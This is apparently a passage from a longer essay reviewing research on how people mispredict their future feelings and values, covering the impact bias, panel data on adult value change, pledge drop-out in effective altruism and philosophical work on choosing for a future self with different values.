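The best-known study concerns university teachers awaiting decisions on tenure, a permanent post. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, wrote to 97 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and to 123 people who had come up for tenure there in the previous ten years. They received replies from 33 of the current assistant professors, 47 people who had won tenure and 20 who had not.

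Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). The assistant professors also predicted how happy they would be at various times, up to ten years ahead, if they won tenure and if they didn't.

| Time since the decision | Won tenure: predicted | Won tenure: reported | Denied tenure: predicted | Denied tenure: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
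| 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years after the decision, the assistant professors expected its outcome to make a difference of about two and a half points. Among those who had been through it, the difference was about half a point. For the later years, the forecasts were close to the reports. The assistant professors were right that they would recover from a refusal, but they overestimated how long it would take.

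The average of 4.71 comes from only seven people, whose answers varied so much that it could easily be off by three quarters of a point. The groups may also have differed from the start. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people who most dread a refusal may work hardest to avoid one, in which case those who are refused would tend to be people who find it less distressing.

Another of their studies has the same weakness but a larger sample, of 532 students. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. Those who had broken up within the past two months rated theirs at 5.42, slightly higher than the 5.27 reported by the students who made the prediction. Some of the breakups were presumably welcome, since some students would have initiated them. Single students, however, correctly predicted how happy people in relationships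 were.

### Forgetting the rest of life

One cause of the bias is focalism, which means thinking only about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. A man who imagines the week after losing his job pictures himself thinking about the job. He leaves out other things that will affect his mood that week, such as his daughter's school play, a leaking roof or a good lunch.

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Wilson and others asked college football fans to predict how a win or a defeat would affect their happiness. The fans overestimated the effect, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When they first wrote out in detail how they would spend the days after the game, including classes, meals and time with friends, their forecasts were more moderate, though still too extreme.

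### Forgetting that one will explain it away

Gilbert and colleagues were more interested in a second cause, which they call immune neglect. People who suffer a setback soon start to reinterpret it, deciding that the job was dull anyway, that the judge was a fool or that the relationship had never been right. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system. Immune neglect is the failure to allow for them when predicting one's feelings.

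If immune neglect matters, people should misjudge how bad events will feel more than how good ones will, because they don't need to explain away good news. Across the first three studies, the bias had an average effect size of about r = 0.4 for bad events and at most r = 0.12 for good ones. But a loss may seem bigger than an equal gain, which would make predictions about it more extreme even without immune neglect.

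The researchers therefore set up a disappointment that was easy for some people to explain away and hard for others. Women students applied for a $25 job by answering questions into a microphone. Some believed that one business student would decide, using questions that had little to do with the job. Others believed that three business students would hear answers to relevant questions, and that an applicant would be rejected only if all three independently agreed. Everyone got a rejection letter. This table shows the change in happiness, on a ten-point scale, for the 39 women who had also made predictions.

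| When and by whom | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| At once, one judge | −2.10 | −0.40 |
| At once, three judges | −2.11 | −0.68 |
| After ten minutes, one judge | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| After ten minutes, three judges | −2.00 | −1.26 |

The women expected to feel equally bad whether one judge or three rejected them. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected by one judge had recovered completely, while those rejected by three felt worse than at first. They had not foreseen that an easy excuse, such as blaming a single judge, would help them recover.

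Immune neglect does not explain most of the error, however. The women had little time to find excuses immediately after reading the letter, yet their predictions for that moment were already about one and a half points too gloomy. The experiment shows that people fail to anticipate the excuses they will find, and that for some other reason they also overestimate how bad they will feel at first.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the neglect may be useful. People may not want something badly if they foresee how easily they could do without it. A student who tells herself in advance that a job is nothing special will suffer less if she doesn't get it, but she will also enjoy it less if she does, and she may not bother to prepare.

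### Choices that can't be undone

People look for reasons to like what they are stuck with, and they need such reasons less when they can still change their minds. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested whether people foresee this.

Researchers offered 64 Harvard students a photography course. Each student took pictures on campus, made two prints and gave one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others were told that the print they gave up would be sent to England that night. Over those days, students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than students who could. The researchers excluded the only student who asked to swap. Other students, who had to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference to how much they liked their print.

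Even the students who experienced this didn't notice it. Those who could swap and those who couldn't said they were equally content with the terms they had been given.

The students knew before choosing whether their choice would be final, so those who couldn't change it may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert removed this problem in a second experiment, in which students ranked nine art posters and chose to receive a copy of either their third or their fourth favourite. They learned whether they could exchange it only after choosing. When they ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, those who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while those who could did not.

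The researchers then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather join. About 66 per cent chose the version that allowed an exchange, and 84 per cent thought the average student would choose it too. So most of them preferred the version in which participants had ended up liking their poster less.

The evidence is thin by current standards. Only 29 people actually went through the poster experiment, and the difference between the two groups was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. It is also doubtful that the 66 per cent were making a mistake, since some may value the freedom to change their minds for its own sake. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to reverse a choice is valuable when people know little about their options and could make a terrible mistake, as with a job or a marriage. Nobody choosing between the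 third- and fourth-best of nine posters could make a mistake that serious.

### When the standard of judgement moves

The students with the unreturnable posters felt better than expected and also changed their ranking, a change in preference that the students who made predictions did not foresee. An error in predicting feelings can therefore include a failure to predict a change in what people count as good.

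Suppose an assistant professor rates life in a university at 8 out of 10 and life as a schoolteacher at 4. He expects to lose four points if he has to leave and teach in a school. After three years of teaching, he now rates it at 7, so he has lost only one point. His forecast was three points too pessimistic because he judged his future life by his present values and did not expect them to change, which is the most extreme form of projection bias.

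This works only if the shift favours what actually happened. If he had come to prize university life even more after losing it, he would have felt worse than he predicted. Focalism, by contrast, involves no change of standard. He might still rate schoolteaching at 4 but be fairly happy because he is too busy to think about it. The size of someone's impact bias is therefore a poor measure of how much their values have unexpectedly changed.

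To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask what people think of the event as well as how happy they are. Gilbert and colleagues did both in 1994, when they questioned 57 people leaving a polling station in Texas after voting for either Ann Richards or George W. Bush as governor. Bush won, and a month later the researchers reached 25 of the voters by telephone. (The article's text and its table disagree about whether 10 or 15 of these had backed Richards.)

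Richards supporters had rated their happiness at 5.00 out of 7 and expected it to fall to 4.07 if Bush won, but after his victory they rated it at 5.33. They had also rated his promise as a governor at 2.93 and predicted that they would give the same rating a month after he won, but their actual rating was 3.60. Bush had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the change.

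This change in opinion of Bush is small, but it is the closest the 1998 studies come to an unforeseen change in values. Some of it may be chance, since people who give very low ratings on one day tend to give slightly higher ones on another. In Schwartz's terms, an opinion of a governor is also an attitude rather than a value, so a Democrat can decide that Bush might be tolerable without caring any less about equality.

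### What the question asks

Levine and colleagues argued that the standard method inflates the impact bias. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time later. When that time comes, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misread the first question and predict how they will feel about the event, which they may do accurately.

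They tested this with 394 American students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half of the students predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference to the predictions. Obama's supporters gave about 7.5 out of 9 either way, and McCain's gave about 3.

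The apparent accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on how the question was worded after the election. Students asked about their general happiness reported much weaker feelings than they had predicted, and their predictions correlated with their reports at only 0.30. Among those asked how they felt about Obama's victory, the correlation was 0.89. McCain's supporters were as unhappy about it as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

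Another 200 students answered one of the two forecasting questions about the 2012 election and then explained how they had understood it. At least three quarters of those asked about their happiness in general thought the question was about the election result.

Levine and colleagues also tried to remove the misunderstanding. Students predicted their general happiness in the week after an exam, and some first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students did worse than they had expected. Without the extra questions, they predicted a happiness of 4.42 out of 9 but reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. With the extra questions, the error was 0.63 points.

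That is a big improvement, but misreading the question may account for little of it. In a follow-up with 163 students, the extra questions raised the predicted happiness after a bad grade by 1.46 points. The researchers attributed only about 0.14 points of that to people understanding the question better. Asking whether a grade will affect one's overall mood also suggests that it might not, much like the football fans' exercise that counteracted focalism.

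### The dispute over the evidence

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about their general happiness after a delay. The error was much smaller when researchers asked about their feelings about the event, or asked immediately after it.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that the analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Their recalculations gave clearly larger errors for questions about the event itself.

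| Question about the feelings people had | 2012 estimate | Wilson and Gilbert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50 (0.35 without the most disputed studies) |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues answered that their critics had recoded only the studies they disliked. They said they had never denied the bias, and they accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their general wellbeing and fail to foresee how fast they will adapt. The two sides still disagree about how well people predict their feelings at moments when the event is on their minds. Even if Wilson and Gilbert's figures are right, people seem to predict those feelings better than their general happiness.

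One dispute was over what counts as a delayed measurement. In another of the 1998 studies, some women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen, answered two routine questions about the writing and then rated their feelings. They were much less upset than women who had read only a summary predicted. Levine and colleagues classed this measurement as delayed, but Wilson and Gilbert thought that absurd because the readers were obviously still thinking about the story.

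Levine and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with 365 people. Forecasters predicted an average distress of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who rated their feelings straight after reading averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The average was 3.41 after the two routine questions and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video.

The result justifies treating two minutes as a delay, but it also supports Wilson and Gilbert. The forecasters were nearly right about the first moment but off by about two points after two minutes, so they badly misjudged how quickly the feeling would fade. The critics reproduced the impact bias with a larger sample than the original study used.

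The job experiment is harder for Levine and colleagues to explain, because the women predicted they would feel much worse than they did, even right after reading the letter. Levine and colleagues counted that experiment as delayed too, presumably because the questionnaire that came with the letter included other questions.

Feelings about an event reveal more about a person's values than general happiness does, because they should shift if the person comes to see the event differently. They seem not to shift over a few days. McCain's supporters still disliked the election result as much as they had expected to, and the students with disappointing grades predicted 4.34 for their happiness about the grade and reported 4.04 within a week. Over a month, the Texas voters softened towards Bush without expecting to. The professors who missed out on tenure were asked years later, but they reported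 only their general happiness, so it is impossible to tell whether they had come to value another kind of work or had simply stopped thinking about the job they lost.

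## How a person can forecast better

When people imagine a future event, they overlook most of what else will be going on and how fast they will adapt. They can avoid both mistakes by starting from a base rate, meaning how much or how often something changes in people in general. Usable base rates exist for values because researchers have surveyed the same adults about them for a decade or more.

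### How much adults' values change

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch adults, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated a list of guiding principles seven times. The researchers grouped the principles into nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition, and subtracted each person's average rating from their ratings so that the scores reflect their priorities.

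Someone who values security more than most people do today may not still do so in twelve years. A rank correlation measures how closely people keep their ranking on a value over time. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place and about 0 if the places change at random. Between 2008 and 2020, it averaged 0.44 across the nine values.

Random error or passing mood probably explains most of why the 0.44 correlation is so low. The correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and few people's values can have changed much in a year. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of how well people's real priorities kept their rank over the other eleven years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016), which used a different questionnaire, found correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 across two successive four-year gaps in 270 young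 adults.

People can also change the order of their own values. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's order in 2008 with their order in 2020. The average correlation between the two orders was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992. For a quarter of that group it was below 0.30, so some people's priorities in their thirties bore little relation to those they had held at about twenty.

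Average priorities change slowly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) analysed the same panel but included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, many of whom had answered only a few times. The table shows the average change within a person, in standard deviations.

| Value | Change per year | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.021 | +0.21 |
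| Hedonism | +0.008 | +0.08 |
| Stimulation | −0.015 | −0.15 |
| Achievement | −0.015 | −0.15 |
| Self-direction, benevolence, conformity | No clear change | No clear change |

The averages don't show some differences by age. Stimulation and achievement became less important to younger adults but hardly changed among older ones, while benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones.

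Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of all the variation in scores was within people, but steady individual trends accounted for only 1 to 2.5 per cent of the variation. Most of the remaining within-person variation must be movement up and down around a fairly stable level, and nobody could forecast that movement ten years ahead.

How people's values change as they age is a better guide than differences between age groups. In the Dutch panel, the youngest generation cared much more about hedonism than the oldest, yet Leijen and colleagues found no decline in hedonism within any generation over the 12 years. A young man who predicted from his grandparents' values that he would lose interest in pleasure would probably have been wrong.

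Trends also don't always continue in a straight line. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed 242 German peace activists from about age 28 to 46. The activists' openness to change fell during their thirties and returned to its original level by their mid-forties. In a representative German panel covering 26 years, openness fell and conservation rose, mostly between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. But that panel measured conservation by asking about a happy partnership and having children, so the rise is weak evidence of greater respect for tradition.

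Trends also differ between countries or periods. Smallenbroek and colleagues note that conservation values fell in Milfont, Milojev and Sibley's (2016) three-year study of 3,962 New Zealanders but rose among the German activists. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, found small changes that rarely matched theory or comparisons between age groups. An average trend therefore deserves modest weight in a forecast.

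### What migration, parenthood and a new career do

Major events seem to change values less than people might expect. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event or a stretch of time. Emigration was associated with changes of about 0.2 standard deviations in conservation, openness and self-enhancement. Time alone was associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46, although the periods varied by study. War and terrorism had a much larger effect on conservation values, 0.94, but that figure comes from only three samples.

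These averages probably ignore direction. Pop and David were looking for change of any kind, and all their averages are positive, even for conservation and openness, which normally move in opposite directions. If they do ignore direction, random error inflates the averages, and an emigrant can't use them to tell which of his values will rise.

Chosen life changes may have little effect on a person's values partly because people choose what already suits them. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, questioned 39 British police recruits in their second week of training and again nine months later. In the second week, the recruits already cared more about conformity and power, and less about self-direction, than other Britons of their age. Nine months later, after some had made arrests, these values had not changed significantly.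 With so few recruits, the researchers could easily have missed a small change.

The same was found among 131 psychology students and 65 business students. The business students cared more about power and less about benevolence and universalism than the psychology students when they arrived, and the gap had not widened by the start of their third year. Applicants who had not yet started their courses already differed in the same way. Some psychology students who planned to go into management came to care more about power, but their values may have changed before their plans did. The clearest adaptation was in a third group, Polish migrants to Britain, whose work, friends, language and home had all changed at once.

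Mothers' values differ from those of childless women partly because motherhood changes them and partly because they differed beforehand. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) found that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation values. But Caroline Wehner and her team found that women who went on to have a child already cared less about status than women who did not, as PsyPost reports in *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals*. Comparing mothers with childless women therefore exaggerates how much having a child will change a woman's ambitions for status.

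### Turning a base rate into a forecast

A person can start with her current score, because for life satisfaction, predicting no change would have been more accurate than people's own predictions. She can then add the average trend for people like her and give a range that widens the further ahead she forecasts.

Suppose Clara, a Dutch graduate of 25, rates all her values several times over a few weeks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Her overall average is 5.0, and her average for security is 5.4, so her score for security is 0.4. From the estimates of Leijen and colleagues, security gained about 0.036 points a year among women graduates of the youngest generation. Individual trends varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.024 points a year. So

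forecast = 0.4 + 0.036 × years

standard deviation of the forecast = 0.024 × years

A single day's rating will also miss her usual level by about 0.4 points, judging by how poorly ratings one year apart agreed. The ranges in this table should contain the outcome about two thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Forecast | Range for her usual level | Range for a single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.82 |
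| 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.52 to 1.00 | 0.30 to 1.22 |

The ranges for her usual level are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that everyone changes in a straight line and treats every departure from it as error. The ranges for a single rating are too wide for the opposite reason, so the right range is somewhere in between. The trend may also not repeat, because the Dutch figures cover a financial crisis and a period of growing fear of terrorism, both of which could have made people care more about security.

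If Clara had rated security only once, she should start her forecast from roughly 0.3 rather than her score of 0.4. Women like her score about 0.1 on average, and a score above that is partly luck. By the same estimates, about 60% of the difference between her score and that average is real.

The method can also estimate which of two values will rank higher in the future, which matters when choosing between a secure job and a freer one. Suppose Clara scores 0.5 on self-direction, which now ranks above security. Self-direction also rose in her group, by about 0.018 points a year. At that rate, her score would reach 0.68 in ten years, compared with 0.76 for security. If the two trends vary independently, there is about a 60 per cent chance that security will outrank self-direction when she is 35. This forecast is only slightly better than a coin toss, which would be useful for Clara to know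 before she chooses a career based on either value.

She can also check her forecasts against one another. Security and stimulation conflict, so as one rises the other usually falls. In the Dutch data, stimulation fell by about 0.045 points a year in Clara's group. If she expects to value both security and stimulation more, she should reconsider those forecasts. Foad and colleagues found some awareness of such conflicts in older adults' forecasts, but not in young people's.

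For a man of 75, the trends are close to zero, so his best forecast is today's score with a range around it.

### Asking someone who has been through it

Nobody has base rates for most particular choices, such as joining a certain firm or moving to a certain village, but someone else has usually made the same choice. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested how well one such person's reaction predicts someone else's.

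In one experiment, 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some based their prediction on his photograph and a profile he had written. Others knew only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. The women who relied on the stranger's rating made errors about half as large. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Those who knew how one other student had felt predicted more accurately than those who knew about the evaluation itself.

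The stranger's report reflects details that imagination leaves out, such as an awkward silence or a good joke. But it is useful only to the extent that people react alike. Suppose women's ratings of such dates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and two women's ratings of the same man correlate at 0.3. The table shows the typical error of four prediction methods.

| Prediction | Typical error |
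|---|---|
| Copy one stranger's rating | 11.8 |
| Predict the average enjoyment of all dates | 10.0 |
| Move 30 per cent of the way from that average to the stranger's rating | 9.5 |
| Use the average rating of very many women who dated him | 8.4 |

Copying one stranger beats predicting the average only if the correlation is above 0.5. The experiment instead compared copying with the women's own imagination, which was easier to beat than the average.

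Even so, most participants believed the profile would have helped them more, and so did people who only judged the two methods. A profile is full of detail, while a single number from a stranger seems to describe only the stranger. People also tend to think they are unusual, like the Canadian students who thought they were less typical of their age than their peers were. People who think their reactions are unusual will see little use in anyone else's.

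The advice is harder to use for values than for dates. A manager can report accurately that he enjoys his work and cares about power, but that doesn't show that the job changed his values. Bardi and colleagues' business students cared about power before they began. A newcomer who wants to know how the job might change her needs to know how it changed people who started with values like hers. Managers can't reliably tell her this from memory, but a panel study that measured their values before and after they took the job could show it.

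### Remembering past change, and feeling close to one's future self

In 2021, Luke and Westberg reminded students of ways they had already changed, but the reminders made no consistent difference to the students' forecasts. One group thought about changes in their taste in music and films, another about changes in their views on social and economic issues, and a third about changes in their opinions on racial equality laws and drug laws.

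No reminded group expected significantly more change on any of these six topics than the group without a reminder. Of 36 comparisons between groups, one was statistically significant, and it showed that students reminded of their views on social and economic issues expected more change on economic issues than those reminded of specific laws. One such result in 36 could easily be due to chance. But with about 70 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a real effect of a third of a point on the five-point scale.

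Even a successful reminder might not improve forecasts. It would lead people to predict more change without helping them predict its direction, and the specific changes people predicted in their life satisfaction were already too large.

In *Identity Over Time*, Reiff, Hershfield and Quoidbach (2020) used the answers of 4,963 Americans in the MIDUS panel who had described themselves on traits such as being calm or caring, both as they were and as they expected to be in ten years. The more alike the two descriptions, the more satisfied people were with their lives ten years later, even after the researchers controlled for initial satisfaction. People who had expected to improve also ended up less satisfied than those who had expected to stay the same.

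This is almost the same measure that Quoidbach and colleagues treated as a sign of illusion in 2013. People who predict little change tend to have better lives later, but that doesn't make their predictions accurate. People with secure jobs and good marriages may rightly expect little change, and may be satisfied for the same reasons. Or people who feel close to their future selves may take better care of them, for example by saving. The panel data can't separate these explanations, and a person who talks herself into feeling that she will stay the same has no reason to think her forecast has improved.

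### Why people can foresee a change they don't want

Better forecasting has an odd consequence for values that it doesn't have for beliefs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for beliefs in *Belief and the Will* (1984), which he called the reflection principle. If a rational person supposes that she will later be 80 per cent confident of something, then on that supposition she should be 80 per cent confident of it now. In symbols, for any claim A and any later level of confidence r,

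confidence now in A, supposing that later confidence in A will be r = r

A rational person's confidence today must equal the average of the levels she might later reach, each weighted by its probability. She can expect her confidence to change, but she can't expect it to change in a known direction. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that a drug works and will read the results of a trial tomorrow. Good results would raise her confidence to 90 per cent and bad ones would lower it to 30. If she thinks the two equally likely, the average is 60, which matches her confidence today. If she were sure that the results would be good, she should already be 90 per cent confident.

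Van Fraassen supported the principle with an argument about bets. Suppose a man is 50 per cent confident that it will rain on Saturday and certain that by Friday he will be 80 per cent confident. Today he thinks 50p is a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. On Friday he will think 80p is a fair price at which to buy it back. If he makes both trades, he loses 30p whether or not it rains.

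The principle has exceptions. David Christensen, another philosopher, imagined someone about to take a drug that will make him confident he can fly. He should not become confident now. The principle holds only when a person expects his beliefs to change through learning, so that his later confidence is evidence about the facts.

A later value is not evidence of that kind. Clara expects security to matter more to her at 35, and her forecast may be excellent, but her present score is not an estimate of something that the later score will measure more accurately. She makes no mistake by caring about security at 0.4 today while predicting 0.76. If she expected her beliefs to change in a known direction, that would show that something was wrong with them, but the Dutch panel recorded this kind of change in the values of her generation.

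Her forecast, however, is a belief, so the reflection principle applies to it. If she expects that next year she will raise her forecast for age 35 from 0.76 to 0.9, she should raise it now. This is a useful check for someone who keeps telling herself that she will take the influence of children or money more seriously once she has them.

A person can also dislike the change she foresees, because her current values are not predictions of her later ones. A student who prizes independence may read the figures, conclude that she will probably come to prefer safety, and be sorry. Molouki and colleagues found that people welcome a rise in most values, but when one value gains priority, others must lose it, so even a welcome change may lower the priority of something a person would rather keep.

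Some philosophers would object that values can be right or wrong, and that people may learn which are right. If a man expects to learn from fatherhood that other people's welfare matters more than he now thinks, and he trusts that later judgement, he has reason to care more about their welfare already. The objection is fair, but it applies only if he has reason to trust the later judgement. Tiredness, habit and the company he keeps will also change his values, and these are more like Christensen's drug than a trial result. He can use panel data to estimate the likely direction and size of the change, but not to determine whether he will have learned something or merely drifted.

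## Deciding now for a self with other values

A person who foresees a change in his values and dislikes it can try to stop his later self from acting on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he expects his ideals to fade with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks her to, which he does in middle age.

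Parfit thinks she should refuse, as Pettigrew (2018) explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. This is puzzling, because people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit's explanation is that the middle-aged man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one who received the promise.

Someone who finds that too strong can still see why the young man wanted the document. If he thinks there is a 50% chance he will keep the land when the time comes, the document doubles the peasants' chance of getting it. If he thinks he will never change, he has no reason to pay a lawyer to draw it up.

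A woman who expects to grow wiser might instead leave choices to her later self, for example by renting a house rather than buying one, or by avoiding training that leads to only one job. A person who foresees no change has no reason either to bind himself or to keep his options open. He may also commit himself to things his later self won't want. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. The trip is a bargain if Erik judges it by his present tastes, as the people in the 2013 concert study may have judged their tickets.

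The careers organisation 80,000 Hours told readers in *We change more than we expect* that they would probably change more over the next decade than they thought. A reader who believes this still doesn't know whether to bind her future self or stay flexible, because that depends on whether she would approve of the change.

### Pledges to give

Members of the effective altruism movement face something like the nobleman's problem. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) describes them as trying to use evidence and reason to do the most good possible. Thousands of people have pledged through the organisation Giving What We Can to donate 10 per cent of their income until they retire. Many are young, and their plans depend on whether they will still care in ten or twenty years.

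Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, reviewed several attempts to count those who left. The table shows the two most informative.

| People followed | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 people giving about 10% of their income, or similar effort | 5 | 64% fell below that level |
| 16 people giving about 50%, or similar effort | 5 | 44% fell below that level, but only about 12% stopped altogether |
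| 69 people at a 2014 retreat | 6 | About 14% dropped out |
| 24 of the 69 who spoke at the retreat | 6 | 4% dropped out |

The first two groups were acquaintances of one member, who classified them from memory, and all the groups were small. Still, the most involved people were clearly the least likely to leave. Todd roughly estimates that over five years about 10 per cent of the most engaged and socially connected members will reduce their involvement, compared with about 40 per cent of people who have taken the pledge but are not otherwise very involved.

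More recent figures for the pledge look worse. In 2014, Giving What We Can estimated that about 5 per cent of members dropped out each year, which would be 23 per cent over five years. Its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* found that only about 30 per cent of pledgers were recording donations on its platform five years after they started. Recording is optional, so some of the other 70 per cent may be keeping their pledge, but surveys of people who had stopped recording found little sign that most were still donating. The previous evaluation had concluded that the average pledger's donations stayed level or rose over time, but the new one concluded that they fall, mainly because fewer people keep giving. Those who continue give about as much as before.

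None of this shows how much people's values changed. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* distinguishes people who stop caring about helping others from people whose circumstances make it harder to act on their concern. A woman who stops donating so she can support a sick parent may have the same priorities as before. The counts also don't include forecasts, so they can't show whether the people who left had underestimated their chance of leaving.

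The figures still matter for planning. Suppose a man intends to save £2,000 a year and give away the whole £10,000 after five years. If he has a 40 per cent chance of losing interest by then, he should expect to give £6,000. If he donates each year instead, and people who lose interest do so halfway through on average, he should expect to give £8,000. Someone who is certain that he won't change will expect to give £10,000 under either plan.

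Like the nobleman, supporters of lifelong pledges reason that altruism may weaken, so people should commit themselves while it is strong. *Considerations against pledging donations for the rest of your life* is by a donor who once gave away more than 100 per cent of a year's disposable income but takes promises too seriously to make a lifelong pledge. People who keep every promise have the most to lose if the pledge turns out to be a mistake, while those who break promises easily get little protection from making one, especially when nobody checks.

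Much of this disagreement comes from confusing forecasts of one's values with forecasts of one's knowledge. A donor may expect to care less about charity later, which is a reason to commit the money now, but also to know more about which charities work, which is a reason to wait. A donor-advised fund allows both, because it commits the money to charity now and lets the donor choose the charity later.

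### Choices that change the chooser

The nobleman knows what he will turn into because he has seen it happen to other people. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, people cannot know beforehand what they will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such experiences as teaching a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changing her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example.

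Paul's example in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is a person deciding whether to become a vampire. To choose rationally, she has to know how much she would value a vampire's life. She can't know that without knowing what the life is like, and only vampires know what it is like. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because the experience could also change her preferences. Even if she could put a value on a vampire's life now, she might value it quite differently once she was living it. Paul thinks much the same is true of becoming a parent.

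Paul proposes deciding instead by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that makes a life good or bad, and that a person could just as well ignore everything except the moral value of having a child.

Pettigrew and several other philosophers prefer to treat one's own future reaction as one more uncertain fact. Suppose 30 per cent of parents would put the utility of being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. A woman who has no reason to think she is unusual can calculate

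expected utility = (0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8

If staying childless has a utility of 0 for her, she should stay childless, even though seven in ten parents are glad to be parents. A modest error in the base rates would reverse this decision. If only 20 per cent of parents were in the unhappiest group and 70 per cent in the middle one, the expected utility of having a child would be +0.7, and she should have the child.

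Paul replies that someone who decides in this way lets other people's reactions stand in for her own, so the decision isn't really hers. Pettigrew answers that she consults the figures only because they are evidence about how she herself will react. That seems right, since a patient's choice of treatment is no less her own because she checked how a medicine affected other patients.

The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a harder objection. She argues that rational decisions require probabilities that amount to knowledge, and that group statistics often don't. About 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year, but someone who knows only that figure doesn't know that a particular man has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying, because he is also 35 and male, and the death rates for those groups may differ. Clara's forecast has the same problem, since it came from data on Dutch women graduates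 of her generation, and she also belongs to many other groups whose changes in values nobody has measured. This is a good reason to widen her range but not to ignore the data, because she still has to choose a job and would otherwise have to rely on her imagination.

### Weighing the selves

Even a person who knows exactly how much she will value each option later has to decide whether to go by her present values or her later ones. Pettigrew argues that she should score each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves would give it, with weights that add up to 1, and choose the option with the highest expected score. She doesn't need to average her beliefs this way because, if she is rational, they already take account of what she expects to learn.

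Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer or to become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the police job leaves very little room for self-direction. At present, police work has a utility of 3 for her and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, she expects to value conformity more, and police work will then have a utility of 10. Conservation work would not change her, so it would stay at 5. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w,

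score for police work = 3w + 10(1 − w)

This is higher than 5 if w is less than 5/7, so she should join the police unless she gives her present self more than about 71 per cent of the weight.

Now suppose Aneri weights her present and future selves equally, but may be wrong about how much she will like police work.

| Later utility she predicts for police work | Score for police work | Score for conservation work | Her choice |
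|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no change) | 3.0 | 5 | Conservation |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5 | Conservation |
| 8 | 5.5 | 5 | Police |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |

If the true figure is 10, predicting 8 leads her to the same choice, but predicting 6 changes her choice and leaves her 1.5 units worse off. Her forecast only has to fall on the same side of 7 as the true figure. Projection bias would push it below 7 if her α were more than about 0.43, and the rough estimates from the snack and mug experiments lie on both sides of that value. A person who predicts no change will choose conservation however she weights her two selves, because she thinks they agree.

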